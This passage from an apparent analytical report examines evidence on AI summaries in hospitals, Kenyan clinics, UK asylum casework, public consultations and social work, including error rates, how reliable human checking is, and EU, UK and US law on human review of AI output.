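The discharge task was going through a process that Duke uses for SmartTasks, which are prompts that staff save for reuse. The more people who will use a SmartTask, the more evidence Duke requires:

| Number of users | What Duke requires |
|---|---|
| 1 | The user checks every output |
| About 1–5 | More than 85% success on accuracy, completeness and relevance, across at least five patients |
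| About 6–20 | At least 30 evaluated runs, including a check for safety, and educational material |
| Everyone eligible | Central approval, then continuing automated checks and audits by an LLM judge |

This is a sensible way to allocate experts' limited time, because a flawed prompt does more damage when hundreds of people use it. Scout also logs each use of a SmartTask, so Duke can trace the people affected if a defect is found later.

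The required tests are too small to rule out uncommon errors, though. If a SmartTask gets a dose wrong in one output in 50, there is a 55% chance that 30 runs would include no such error (0.98^30). Even if one did appear, the reviewer would have to recognise it. The automated checks at the last stage could catch some of the errors missed earlier, but LLM judges are weak at detecting omissions. Yeh and colleagues note that nobody has independently validated the thresholds.

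The process also covers only a small part of Scout's use. By August 2026, staff had saved 752 SmartTasks, but only two were approved for use across the health system. All SmartTasks together accounted for 19% of tasks. More than half of all tasks used prompts that staff had tried on only one patient, so for most tasks the only safeguard against a bad prompt is the person reading the answer.

### Loading the chart instead of searching it

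Stanford's ChatEHR also lets staff ask questions about a patient's chart, but it loads the records directly into the language model. If the records are too long, it splits them into pieces, processes the pieces in parallel and combines the results, as Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026) explain in *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*. An old note therefore can't be missed because a search engine ranked it too low. The model can still leave the note out of its answer, and the user can still exclude it by choosing too short a time range.

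At the time of that report, ChatEHR did not link its claims to the record. Stanford planned to add links and, in the training video, told users to verify answers before relying on them. By July 2026, ChatEHR had more than 3,400 active users, according to Shah Lab's *ChatEHR*.

An LLM judge checked 719 summaries from the first three months after the general launch. It found an average of 2.33 unsupported claims per summary, made up of 0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies. Half the summaries had at most one unsupported claim. In an earlier sample, most errors involved the order of events, numbers, who had done what, or the overall plan of care.

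Duke's LLM judge flagged only about 0.7 claims per Scout output as unsupported, but the two hospitals used different judges and tasks. Duke's researchers checked 17 of their judge's flags by hand and found that 11 were false alarms. If Stanford's judge was wrong as often, ChatEHR's summaries would actually contain about 0.8 unsupported claims each.

The usefulness of the summaries also depends heavily on the task. In Stanford's early pilots, reviewers judged that two-thirds of the summaries written for visits to an ear, nose and throat clinic were usable, compared with one in eight drafts of nurses' end-of-shift summaries.

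Shah and colleagues estimate that ChatEHR's chat interface saves time worth $2.2 million a year. They assumed that each of about 300 daily queries saves ten minutes, and valued that time at $120 an hour. A typical case in the Scout trial took slightly less than ten minutes from start to finish without AI. If each query saved 3.6 minutes, as AI did per case in that trial, the total would be about $800,000 a year.

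Some benefits of AI summaries are hard to value in money. In one testimonial, a pathologist had run almost 70 stains on a lymph node without identifying the type of cancer. ChatEHR found a diagnosis from another hospital, which led specialists to a definite answer. A single case can't show how often this happens, but it illustrates how a summary could improve a decision by finding something a doctor would otherwise have missed.

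Shah and colleagues also warn that people may check AI text less as they get used to it. They recommend tracking how often users look at the source documents.

### Discharge summaries that felt faster

In a separate pilot, Stanford tested a tool called MedAgentBrief that drafts the account of a patient's stay for the discharge summary. Each night, it read the patient's notes and emailed a draft to the physician in charge, who could use, edit or ignore it. Eleven physicians took part for ten weeks in 2025. epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) reports that they used AI text in 57% of 384 discharges.

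Physicians gave detailed feedback on 100 drafts. They reported omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and fabrications in 2, and rated 88 as having no potential for harm. These figures may make the tool look better than it was, because physicians left 43% of all drafts unused, but only 12 of the 100 reviews covered an unused draft.

Some omissions were of events that happened after the tool had written its overnight draft, some were of laboratory and pathology results that were not in the notes it read, and some were of details that were available but that the model did not treat as important. Some drafts also failed to show that a diagnosis was uncertain, according to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*. The study counted these as omissions, but leaving out the uncertainty is also a distortion if it leads a reader to mistake a possible diagnosis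 for a definite one.

A physician rated one draft as likely to cause moderate harm. Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* explains that the draft described a patient's switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics but did not mention that the patient had already finished a nine-day course of treatment and was taking the tablets to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition. Another doctor could have concluded that the original infection still needed treatment. Independent reviewers later decided that the draft posed no risk.

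The physicians could often check a draft against their own memory of the patient, which most readers of a chart summary cannot do. But a physician on the research team found the drafts most helpful for complex patients she had first met shortly before discharge, and these were the patients for whom she would have been least able to notice an omission.

The physicians thought the tool saved them more time than it did. On average, they estimated that it saved over ten minutes per summary, and nearly a third estimated more than 15. For the seven physicians with earlier data, the median time spent on a summary fell from 10.7 to 7.8 minutes, which could be due to chance. The computer logs counted only time spent in the summary, so they may have missed some time saved on reading the chart. Still, a hospital that relied on its doctors' estimates would probably overstate the savings. Editing a draft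 can even take longer than writing from scratch, as it did in the Dartmouth study of patient messages.

The physicians' average burnout score fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4, although scores rose for two of the ten who answered. The pilot had no comparison group, so it cannot show that the tool caused the change. Editing a draft may be less tiring than starting from a blank page, even when it takes nearly as long. According to epocrates, the researchers warned that this benefit could disappear if hospitals respond by giving doctors more patients.

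Stanford switched the tool off in April 2026 because the company that supplies its record system was about to release a similar one. The pilot's error rates do not apply to the new product, which may make different mistakes.

### Which studies measured decisions?

None of the studies of Scout, ChatEHR's chat interface, discharge summaries or patient messages measured decisions directly. The Scout trial came closest, because some of its tasks included a judgement, such as whether a patient's depression met the criteria for treatment resistance. But the evaluators scored each report as a whole, and only two participants did the depression task. Stanford tracked what happened after ChatEHR screened charts for patients who might benefit from hospice care. Staff referred 20% of the patients they had confirmed as suitable, but there was no comparison with patients found without AI. A UCLA trial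 of chart summaries with 284 physicians is much larger than Duke's, but its results do not appear to be public yet.

### An assistant that reads the clinician's notes

The two Kenyan studies took place at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the chain's assistant, AI Consult. Whenever a clinician finishes part of the patient's record, such as the diagnosis or the list of drugs, the software sends the record so far to a language model. The model returns a green tick, an optional yellow warning or a red warning that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. The clinician can still reject the advice.

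Here the clinician writes the record and the AI reviews it, which reverses the roles in a synthesis system. The clinician also commits to a judgement before seeing the AI's. Penda had first tried a version that gave feedback only when clinicians asked for it, but they used it in just 60% or so of visits.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports the later and more rigorous study, which randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without AI Consult. They treated 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Experts reviewed the records of 2,000 visits. Clinicians with AI Consult had about 1.7 times the odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis, an appropriate treatment plan and a comprehensive note.

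AI Consult receives only what the clinician types, so a clinician can satisfy it by writing a fuller note without changing the patient's treatment. Better records therefore don't prove that care improved. The trial found no clear difference in correct antibiotic use or in how often clinicians started treatment for high blood pressure. The Nigerian study described earlier showed a similar gap between what the notes suggested and what doctors found when they examined the patients.

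Clinicians often did not fully follow good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts judged the clinician's response unjustified in 72% of cases. Requiring someone to acknowledge a warning does not ensure that they act on it.

### Why the raw and adjusted results point in different directions

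The trial mainly tested whether AI Consult reduced treatment failure within 14 days. The failure rate was slightly higher in the AI group (2.2%) than in the other group (2.0%), but the adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), which suggests lower odds of failure with AI.

Both figures can be correct. The researchers randomised clinicians, who treated different numbers of patients at different clinics, so the two groups had different mixes of clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, the AI group had 1,088 patients and the other group had 401. At Pipeline, the AI group had 90 and the other group had 585. If the AI group had more of its patients at clinics where treatment fails more often, its overall failure rate could be higher even if AI helped at every clinic.

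An invented example with two clinics shows how:

| | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-risk clinic | 20 of 500 (4.0%) | 32 of 1,000 (3.2%) |
| Lower-risk clinic | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) | 4 of 500 (0.8%) |
| Both clinics | 30 of 1,500 (2.0%) | 36 of 1,500 (2.4%) |

AI reduces failures by a fifth at each clinic, but total failures are higher with AI because two-thirds of the AI group's patients attend the higher-risk clinic. An adjusted analysis in effect compares patients within each clinic and gives an odds ratio of about 0.8.

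The real analysis also allowed for differences between clinicians. Its estimates favoured AI at 14 of the 16 clinics, which fits this explanation, although each clinic's estimate was very imprecise.

The adjusted result is the better guide to AI Consult's effect, but it does not establish a benefit because it is compatible with anything from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Serious harm was too rare to compare reliably, with 14 hospitalisations or deaths in the AI group and 17 in the other. The researchers estimate that detecting a modest difference in these outcomes would take more than 100,000 patients.

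The earlier study by Korom and colleagues covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics in the same chain. Independent physicians who reviewed visit records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with AI Consult than among those without it. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had AI Consult said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of other patients. This difference could be due to chance. In both studies, the records clearly improved, but any effect on patients was too small to confirm.

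Staff from Penda and OpenAI, which made the model behind AI Consult, co-wrote the earlier study. Penda also encouraged clinicians to use the tool, and the effect grew after this encouragement began. The later trial added no incentives, so it may better reflect what would happen at a clinic that just installed the software.

Clinicians may also have learned from the tool. Among clinicians who used it in the earlier study, the share of visits that triggered an initial red warning fell from 45% to 35%. If some clinicians in the trial's comparison group had used AI Consult before and remembered its advice, the trial would understate how much the tool helps clinicians who have never used it.

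## What happened when governments used AI summaries?

British public bodies have used AI to condense asylum interviews, sort replies to public consultations and write up social workers' meetings. Official evaluations of the asylum and consultation tools found they saved time without making the work worse. But those evaluations tested the tools alongside human checks that officials later reduced or planned to reduce. In the asylum pilot, specialists checked every interview summary before a caseworker saw it, but in the first months after the national launch, experts checked about three in every thousand.

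### Two tools for asylum caseworkers

The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, interviews asylum seekers, and the transcript can run to 50 pages or more. A caseworker decides each claim using the transcript, other evidence and official notes on the applicant's home country. Two AI systems help caseworkers do this. Asylum Case Summarisation condenses the transcript into a short document, and Asylum Policy Search is a chat assistant that finds and summarises information in the country notes.

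The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) compares caseworkers who had each tool with others who did not:

| | Interview summariser | Country-policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot period | May–June and September–October 2024 | October–December 2024 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
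| Survey respondents who would keep using it | 65% of 26 | 54% of 39 |
| Source references | None | Yes |

Caseworkers logged their own times, and the evaluation does not mention assigning them to the groups at random, so the savings are approximate.

The 23 minutes saved was a 32% reduction, which implies that caseworkers took about 72 minutes to review a transcript without a summary and 49 minutes with one. The Home Office requires them to read all the evidence whether or not they have a summary. At 250 words a minute, a person can read about 18,000 words in 72 minutes and about 12,000 in 49. Caseworkers with a summary may have spent less time rereading and hunting for details, which would fit their comments that it refreshed their memory of a case. They may also have skimmed parts of the transcript, which would risk missing evidence that is important to someone's case. The evaluation does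 not establish which of these happened.

### What the pilot could not detect

The Home Office found no sign that either tool affected the quality of decisions. Reviewers checked a sample of decisions from each group, and a similar share passed. The evaluation doesn't give the sample sizes, but for the summariser they cannot have exceeded the 429 logged cases. Even if reviewers had checked all 429 and about three-quarters had passed, the comparison's margin of error would have been roughly ten percentage points in either direction.

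Reviewers also attributed none of the failed decisions to the tools. But a reviewer would have to compare a summary with the transcript to blame it for a missed fact, and the evaluation does not mention such comparisons.

Technical specialists reviewed every summary before caseworkers saw it and removed the 9% they judged inaccurate or incomplete. Caseworkers handled those cases without a summary. The pilot therefore measured the effect of AI summaries that specialists had already checked, and it seems to have left the specialists' time out of the savings. Checking a summary for omissions requires reading the transcript, which could easily take longer than the 23 minutes saved.

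The Home Office interviewed 11 people to find out whether caseworkers relied too much on the summaries. None thought that a summary had influenced their decisions, or could have, because it did not replace any step in the process. But the shopping experiment suggested that people can be influenced by a summary without noticing. The Home Office could have tested reliance better by giving caseworkers the rejected summaries with the transcripts of already decided claims and counting how many of the errors they noticed, as in a planted-error study but with real errors.

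### Source references for only one tool

The summariser's designers left out source references to keep the pilot technically simple. Caseworkers who doubted a claim had to find the passage in the transcript, and some said the summaries saved them little time as a result. The search assistant does give references, and caseworkers need to open the full country document before relying on it in a decision. The Home Office also limited what the assistant could do, partly to keep caseworkers from depending on it too much.

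The summariser needs these protections at least as much as the assistant does. Many caseworkers use the same country notes, so if the assistant misreports one, somebody may notice and the correction will help everyone. An error in an interview summary affects only that claim, and few people could spot it. According to Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, the claimant is best placed to spot it and can correct the interview record, but cannot see the summary.

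### From pilot to national use

All asylum caseworkers have had the search assistant since July 2025 and the summariser since April 2026. A week before the summariser's launch, Home Office minister Alex Norris gave the figures from the 2024 pilot in a written reply to an MP's question about error rates (*Asylum*, 2026). Specialists had removed 9% of the summaries, and 23% of users were not fully confident in the rest. The 23% appears to be six people, since only 26 answered the survey.

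On 28 April, the day after the tool went live, Norris answered another question, this one about how the department would keep faulty summaries from reaching caseworkers. He wrote that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim, and that routine quality checks cover whether they considered every document. The arrangements for evaluating the summariser were still "being set out". He did not say that specialists would check summaries in advance, as they had in the pilot.

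Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026, reports that Home Office experts checked only 0.3% of the summaries generated between April and July, and that the error rate was higher in live samples than in the pilot. The group campaigns to ban AI from immigration decisions and has commissioned a legal opinion critical of the tools, but the report draws on ministers' replies and official disclosures. Illingworth reports that 45 of 203 summaries failed the live checks, or 22% (95% confidence interval about 17% to 28%).

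If both sources describe the same checks, the Home Office generated roughly 68,000 summaries in those months, and about 15,000 of them would have failed. A sample of 203 is large enough for a useful estimate of the error rate if the experts chose the summaries at random, but checking it can protect only the claimants whose summaries are in it.

The rise from 9% to 22% may have happened because the experts applied a stricter standard than the pilot's specialists did, not because the summaries got worse. The strictness of the standard made a large difference in the scribe study. The tools also run on an old model, which Open Rights Group identifies as OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024. A current model might make fewer errors.

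Accounts of the search assistant conflict too. Open Rights Group says there is no quality control on the text the assistant generates, while Norris describes continuing tests by experts and an inbox for reporting errors. Both could be right if the experts test sample questions but nobody routinely checks the answers that caseworkers receive.

Because so few summaries are checked in advance, the main safeguard is that caseworkers read the transcript themselves. Norris says they are required to, but Illingworth writes that they actually read the summary instead. Caseworkers under pressure may not follow the rule, so the Home Office could find out more by recording how long they keep each transcript open and how far they scroll.

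There is some reason to doubt that caseworkers always read closely. In *An inspection of asylum casework*, the borders inspector John Tuckett (2026) found that the main asylum units had missed their quality targets for over two years. He attributes this partly to managers' focus on productivity and partly to rushed recruitment and shortened training. He also criticises the limited quality checks, the same kind of safeguard that Norris cites. The inspection ended in December 2025, so the summariser did not cause these problems. But caseworkers under pressure to decide claims quickly have a strong reason to read a summary instead of the transcript.

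Tuckett's office may inspect the Home Office's asylum tools next year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The Home Office told WIRED that it regularly monitors the tools and will publish updated evaluations.

### Sorting replies to public consultations

An error in an asylum summary can change one person's life. When an AI sorts thousands of public comments, many individual errors have little effect on the result, and the greater danger is that it will miss an argument entirely.

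The UK government runs about 600 public consultations a year, and some receive more than 100,000 responses. A government team called the Incubator for AI built a tool, Consult, to sort the responses. A language model reads the responses to each question and proposes a list of themes, which officials edit and approve. The model then labels each response with the themes it mentions, so officials can see how common each theme is.

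Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *Consult Evaluation*, report on the tool's first live use, in a Scottish consultation on regulating cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. Six officials divided the responses between them, checked Consult's labels and corrected any they disagreed with. The researchers then compared the original labels with the corrected ones using the F1 score, which combines two measures:

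precision = correct labels the AI gave ÷ all labels the AI gave

recall = correct labels the AI gave ÷ all labels it should have given

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a response mentions safety and cost, but Consult labels it only "safety". Precision is then 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67, compared with 1 for a perfect match.

Consult's average score was 0.76, and officials left its labels unchanged for 60% of responses. The median check took 23 seconds. Officials added 1,671 labels and removed 763, so in their judgement Consult missed themes more than twice as often as it assigned wrong ones.

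Consult was especially poor at flagging responses that its list of themes did not cover. It could label a response "Other" if the reason given was not on the list, but it used that label only 47 times, while officials used it 793 times. Some of the officials' labels were mistakes or recorded general opposition, but others marked themes that the list lacked. Officials later found that most of these missing themes had been on a longer list that Consult produced at the start. They were lost somewhere between that list and the final one, which both the model and the officials had edited.

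### Did the reviewers see the AI's labels first?

Officials saw each response on screen with Consult's labels beside it, and if they agreed with the labels, they only had to save and move on. This could have anchored their judgments to Consult's and raised the agreement rate.

The timings suggest that officials had time to read the responses but not to think about them for long. Responses that took 20 to 30 seconds to check averaged 48 words, which would take about 11 seconds to read at 250 words a minute. That leaves roughly 10 to 20 seconds to compare the response with a list of 10 to 18 themes. An official could easily spot a wrong label in that time, but might overlook a missing one.

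A much larger evaluation, the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), used the same approach. In it, 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses to a consultation on health and disability benefits. When one person reviewed each response, they left Consult's labels unchanged 73% of the time, and its F1 score was 0.816. When two people separately reviewed the same response, their final labels were identical 65% of the time, and their F1 score against each other was 0.710. The Incubator for AI concludes that Consult's labels were closer to the reviewers' than the reviewers' were to each other's.

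But both reviewers started from Consult's labels, so this result is likely even if the labels are mediocre. Suppose each reviewer changes the labels on a random 20% of responses. Each will agree with Consult 80% of the time, but they will agree with each other only about 64% of the time, because a change by either usually makes them differ. The two scores also came from different responses, and policy experts gave feedback on the themes between the two measurements.

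Scores for responses submitted through a campaign website changed a lot between rounds. In the first round, Consult scored about 0.46 and 0.42 against human reviewers, who scored about 0.48 against each other. In the second round, with one reviewer per response, Consult scored 0.86. The themes may have improved between rounds, or the second group of reviewers may have been more willing to accept the labels they were shown.

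DSIT's *Consult*, the science and technology ministry's official record of the tool, describes an earlier test that compared Consult with two policy advisers. The advisers labelled 200 responses to each of three questions, apparently without seeing the AI's labels, and a senior adviser decided the right answers. The two advisers matched the senior adviser's themes 70% to 73% of the time, compared with 62% for Consult. Consult took three minutes, compared with six hours for the people, and cost far less. The advisers also made procedural mistakes, such as skipping part of a response, on about 2.5% of responses.

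The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) reports that a similar tool scored 0.93 when researchers corrected its labels and 0.75 when people had labelled the responses without seeing the tool's labels. The department acknowledges that anchoring may affect the 0.93 score.

The 18-point gap probably overstates that effect, because the two tests used different responses. Crowdsourced workers also helped label most of the questions in the blind test. On the three questions that the department's own researchers labelled, the tool averaged 0.82. That still leaves an 11-point gap, which could come from anchoring, easier questions or both. The clearest test would be to divide one set of responses at random between reviewers who can see the AI's labels and reviewers who can't.

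### How much do wrong labels matter?

Officials usually care more about which themes are most common than about exact counts. In Scotland, correcting Consult's labels moved themes by an average of less than one place in the rankings for four of the six questions, and by just over one place for the other two. A few themes moved further, including one on each of two questions that moved five places.

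Errors that mostly affected one group of people would not balance out in this way. The disability benefits evaluation found no sign of this. Consult scored 0.819 on responses from people who reported a disability or health condition and 0.815 on responses from people who did not, although reviewers had again seen the AI's labels first.

Rankings are also weak evidence of whether officials found the most important argument. The Department for Transport points out that people choose whether to respond to a consultation, so the most common theme should not necessarily influence policy most. For example, one engineer's explanation of why a proposed bridge would be unsafe may matter more than a thousand complaints about its colour. The department's tool therefore keeps a separate list of rare but relevant points, which reviewers also check.

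### When officials stop checking every response

The Scottish officials told Makinson and colleagues that they would prefer not to check every response in future, but were uneasy about trusting the results without human checks. In a May 2025 press release, *Government-built “Humphrey” AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time*, the UK government announced that Consult would soon handle major consultations without officials reviewing each response.

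National Technology's *Government reveals AI sped up decision to axe Ofwat* reports that Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours for £240, and that experts spent 22 hours checking the results. At the Scottish pace of 23 seconds per response, they could have checked about 3,400 responses in that time, or 7% of the total.

Officials who work this way still review the list of themes but no longer review the label on each response. This is a sensible use of their time, because a wrong label affects one response, whereas a missing theme affects every response that mentions it. The Department for Transport came to a similar view and made reviewing individual labels optional.

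The department had also hoped to use the model's confidence to show how reliable each label was. But the model assigned near-certain probabilities to every label tested, including those that reviewers thought were wrong. Reviewing only the low-confidence labels would therefore have left almost every label unchecked.

Officials need a good way to find themes that the AI missed. The Scottish officials judged each theme on Consult's list by reading example responses, at first three per theme and later ten. Examples of listed themes are unlikely to reveal an absent one, although officials could also check the longer list. The Department for Transport's reviewers also read a random sample of responses, which can reveal missed themes. If 2% of responses make a point that the AI missed, a random sample of 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one. Reading that sample would take four hours at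 the reviewers' average pace of 160 minutes per 100 responses.

Officials in Scotland found approving the themes hard work and said it did not get easier with practice. They worried about getting the list exactly right because they could not change it later. Afterwards, they advised other departments to trust the AI's themes more and change them less. That might save time, but some of the officials' changes were valuable. For example, Consult had put all legally protected characteristics into one theme, and the officials split it because they needed to know what people had said about each.

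### How carefully should a social worker check?

Many British social workers use AI tools that transcribe their meetings and can summarise them for the case file. One such tool was in use at 85 local authorities in 2025. *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026) describes a small study by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of AI on society. The study drew on social workers and people who buy or evaluate the tools, across 17 local authorities. The social workers were overwhelmingly enthusiastic, and many said the tools gave them more time with the people they support.

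The social workers took full responsibility for what the AI wrote, but they had very different ideas of what checking it involved. Some spent a few minutes on it, and others spent hours. This may be partly because some wanted only a transcript, while others also used the summary. It was also unclear how much checking was enough, and Parker calls for clearer guidance and more research on whether these checks work.

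Some of the errors they caught were serious, including false reports of suicidal thoughts. A social worker who was at the meeting has a good chance of noticing such a mistake. A colleague who takes over the case, or a judge who later reads the record as evidence, cannot check it against their own memory of the meeting.

Other problems may be invisible to anyone who checks one record at a time. Parker warns of slight but persistent gender bias in AI summaries. If a tool tends to describe women's needs as a little less serious than men's, each summary could look reasonable to the social worker who reviews it. A council could find the pattern only by comparing many summaries, for example by changing the person's gender in a set of transcripts and summarising them again.

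Parker acknowledges that AI records could still be as good as an overstretched social worker's notes, or better. Councils have little evidence to judge this. Tight budgets encourage them to adopt the tools after brief pilots, and they have no detailed information on how the products compare in accuracy or bias.

Most of the social workers could decide how to use the time they saved. One team leader thought this might change, for example if employers responded with larger caseloads or shorter appointments. A social worker who now spends an hour checking a difficult record might then have only a few minutes for it.

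## What does the law require of the human reviewer?

Laws in the EU, the UK and the US give weight to human review, but they specify little about how carefully a person must check an AI summary. How EU and UK data protection law treats a decision depends partly on whether a person really took part in it. The EU's AI Act requires the makers of some systems to design them so that people can oversee them. A US rule exempts some clinical software from regulation if a doctor can review the basis of its advice. None of these laws sets a minimum time for checking or a share of errors that reviewers must catch.

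### When preparing a decision counts as making it

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article allows such decisions only when they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents.

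An employer can't avoid Article 22 just by having someone sign each decision. Under guidelines that European data protection regulators adopted in 2018, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. A caseworker who reads only an AI summary might not be considering all the relevant data, because most of it is only in the file.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) went further in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) and applied Article 22 to a step that comes before the human decision. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay loans. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked for her data, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It said its clients made the actual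 decisions.

The court set out three conditions for Article 22 to apply: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. It held that producing SCHUFA's score was itself such a decision. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include a score, and everyone agreed that the scoring was automated profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone. The effect was significant because banks drew "strongly" on the score, and a low one led to refusal in almost all cases.

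The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If the score were only a preparatory step, SCHUFA would not have to explain it, and the bank could not because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the ruling puts the duty to comply on the company that produces the score as well as on the lender.

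This reasoning is harder to apply to a written summary. An AI can produce a summary without human help, and a statement that an applicant's account is unreliable evaluates the applicant, but a list of events in date order doesn't obviously evaluate anyone. The condition about effects is even harder to meet, because a low credit score points to refusal, whereas two caseworkers could read the same summary and reach opposite decisions. Someone challenging a summary would need evidence that it usually settles the outcome, perhaps from comparing decisions on the same files with and without it.

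The gap in protection is also smaller when the same authority produces the summary and makes the decision, since it holds all the records needed to explain both. The gap would be larger if an outside company produced the summaries and kept its method secret.

The SCHUFA reasoning therefore probably covers a summary that rates an applicant's credibility, if caseworkers nearly always follow the rating. It probably doesn't cover a neutral chronology, even if the caseworker reads nothing else. But omitting one fact from the chronology could change the outcome as surely as a low rating could.

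### Meaningful involvement in the UK

The SCHUFA ruling came after Brexit and does not bind UK courts. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has also replaced the UK's version of Article 22, and the new rules took effect in February 2026. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but ministers can make regulations about what counts.

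If a significant decision is solely automated, the organisation must tell the person affected and let them comment, contest the decision and have a human intervene. For most data, these safeguards replace the old ban on such decisions. Solely automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as someone's health, religion or sexual orientation, remain largely prohibited. Asylum interviews and medical charts contain a lot of sensitive data, so whether a decision counts as solely automated matters most for the summaries this law might affect.

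A caseworker who approves a recommendation without reading it is clearly not meaningfully involved. The test is harder to apply to one who spends half an hour carefully reading and considering a summary, because that caseworker exercises real judgement but only on facts the AI selected. The only factor the Act names is profiling, which is little help because a factual summary may involve none. A court could reasonably find that the caseworker took the decision, and other areas of law would then have to address any evidence the summary left out.

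### Oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers, the companies or public bodies that develop high-risk systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and ignore or override it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, particularly when the system provides information for human decisions. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

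Awareness alone is a weak safeguard, since bad advice still misled physicians who had spent 20 hours learning about AI. A provider could show more convincingly that its design works by testing whether reviewers catch planted errors, but Article 14 doesn't specifically require such a test.

These duties apply only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because its use is on a list in the Act, or because it is part of a regulated product that needs an outside safety assessment. What matters is its intended purpose:

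| What the system does in the EU | High-risk? | Main duties start |
|---|---|---|
| Summarises interviews to help officials examine asylum claims | Probably, as a listed use | 2 December 2027 |
| Summarises files to help officials assess eligibility for benefits | Probably, as a listed use | 2 December 2027 |
| Summarises charts to guide treatment | Yes, if it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment | 2 August 2028 |
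| Sorts replies to public consultations | Probably not | – |

A general-purpose chatbot can also be high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider can't avoid the rules by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service if its marketing promotes them. The draft, which the Commission published for comment in May, is not binding.

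A system with a listed use can still be exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm and meets one of four conditions. Cuatrecasas, a law firm, lists these as performing a narrow procedural task, improving work a person has already completed, detecting patterns in decisions without replacing human assessment, and preparing for an assessment. The provider of a summariser would probably rely on the last condition. The Act's introduction gives indexing, searching and text processing as examples of preparatory work, and text processing could arguably include summarising.

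But the Commission reads the exemption narrowly. Cuatrecasas reports that it does not cover a component of a larger system if the system's combined output materially influences a decision about an individual. It would therefore be hard to exempt a summary that a caseworker uses to learn what an asylum seeker said. Profiling rules out the exemption altogether, as a lawyer points out in ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines*.

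A provider also can't take a system out of the high-risk category "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement", according to the draft quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026). This is sensible, because otherwise a provider could avoid the duty to make oversight effective by merely promising oversight. The kind of human involvement may still help to show that the system's task is only preparatory.

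None of the high-risk duties applies yet. The duties for listed uses were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them a few weeks beforehand. Systems already in use when the duties start are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An asylum office that launched a summariser in early 2027 could therefore use it for more than three years before Article 14 applied.

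The same regulation weakened a training duty already in force. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough, but now they have to take measures to support that understanding.

### Reviewing the basis of clinical advice

In the United States, whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that supports clinical decisions depends partly on whether a clinician can check the software's advice. Since 2016, some of this software has been exempt because it does not count as a medical device. To qualify, it must display or analyse medical information without processing images or signals such as heart tracings, and it must support or provide recommendations to a health professional. The professional must also be able to "independently review the basis" of the recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

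The FDA revised its guidance on this rule, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, in January 2026. It recommends that developers explain the software's inputs and method in plain language and point out missing patient data. The FDA is now more lenient toward software that offers only one recommendation, if only one would be clinically appropriate. Software for urgent decisions still falls outside the exemption, because the clinician may not have time to review the basis for its recommendations.

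The rule fits recommendations better than summaries. If software recommends a CT scan with contrast dye, a doctor can review the guideline and test results behind that advice. But source links cannot lead her to a dye reaction that a summary left out, so to review the summary's basis properly, she would also need to know which records the system searched and be able to search the rest.

The rule also concerns what the software lets the doctor do, not what the doctor actually does, so a developer could meet this condition by providing links that hardly anyone opens.

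### The legal opinion on the asylum tools

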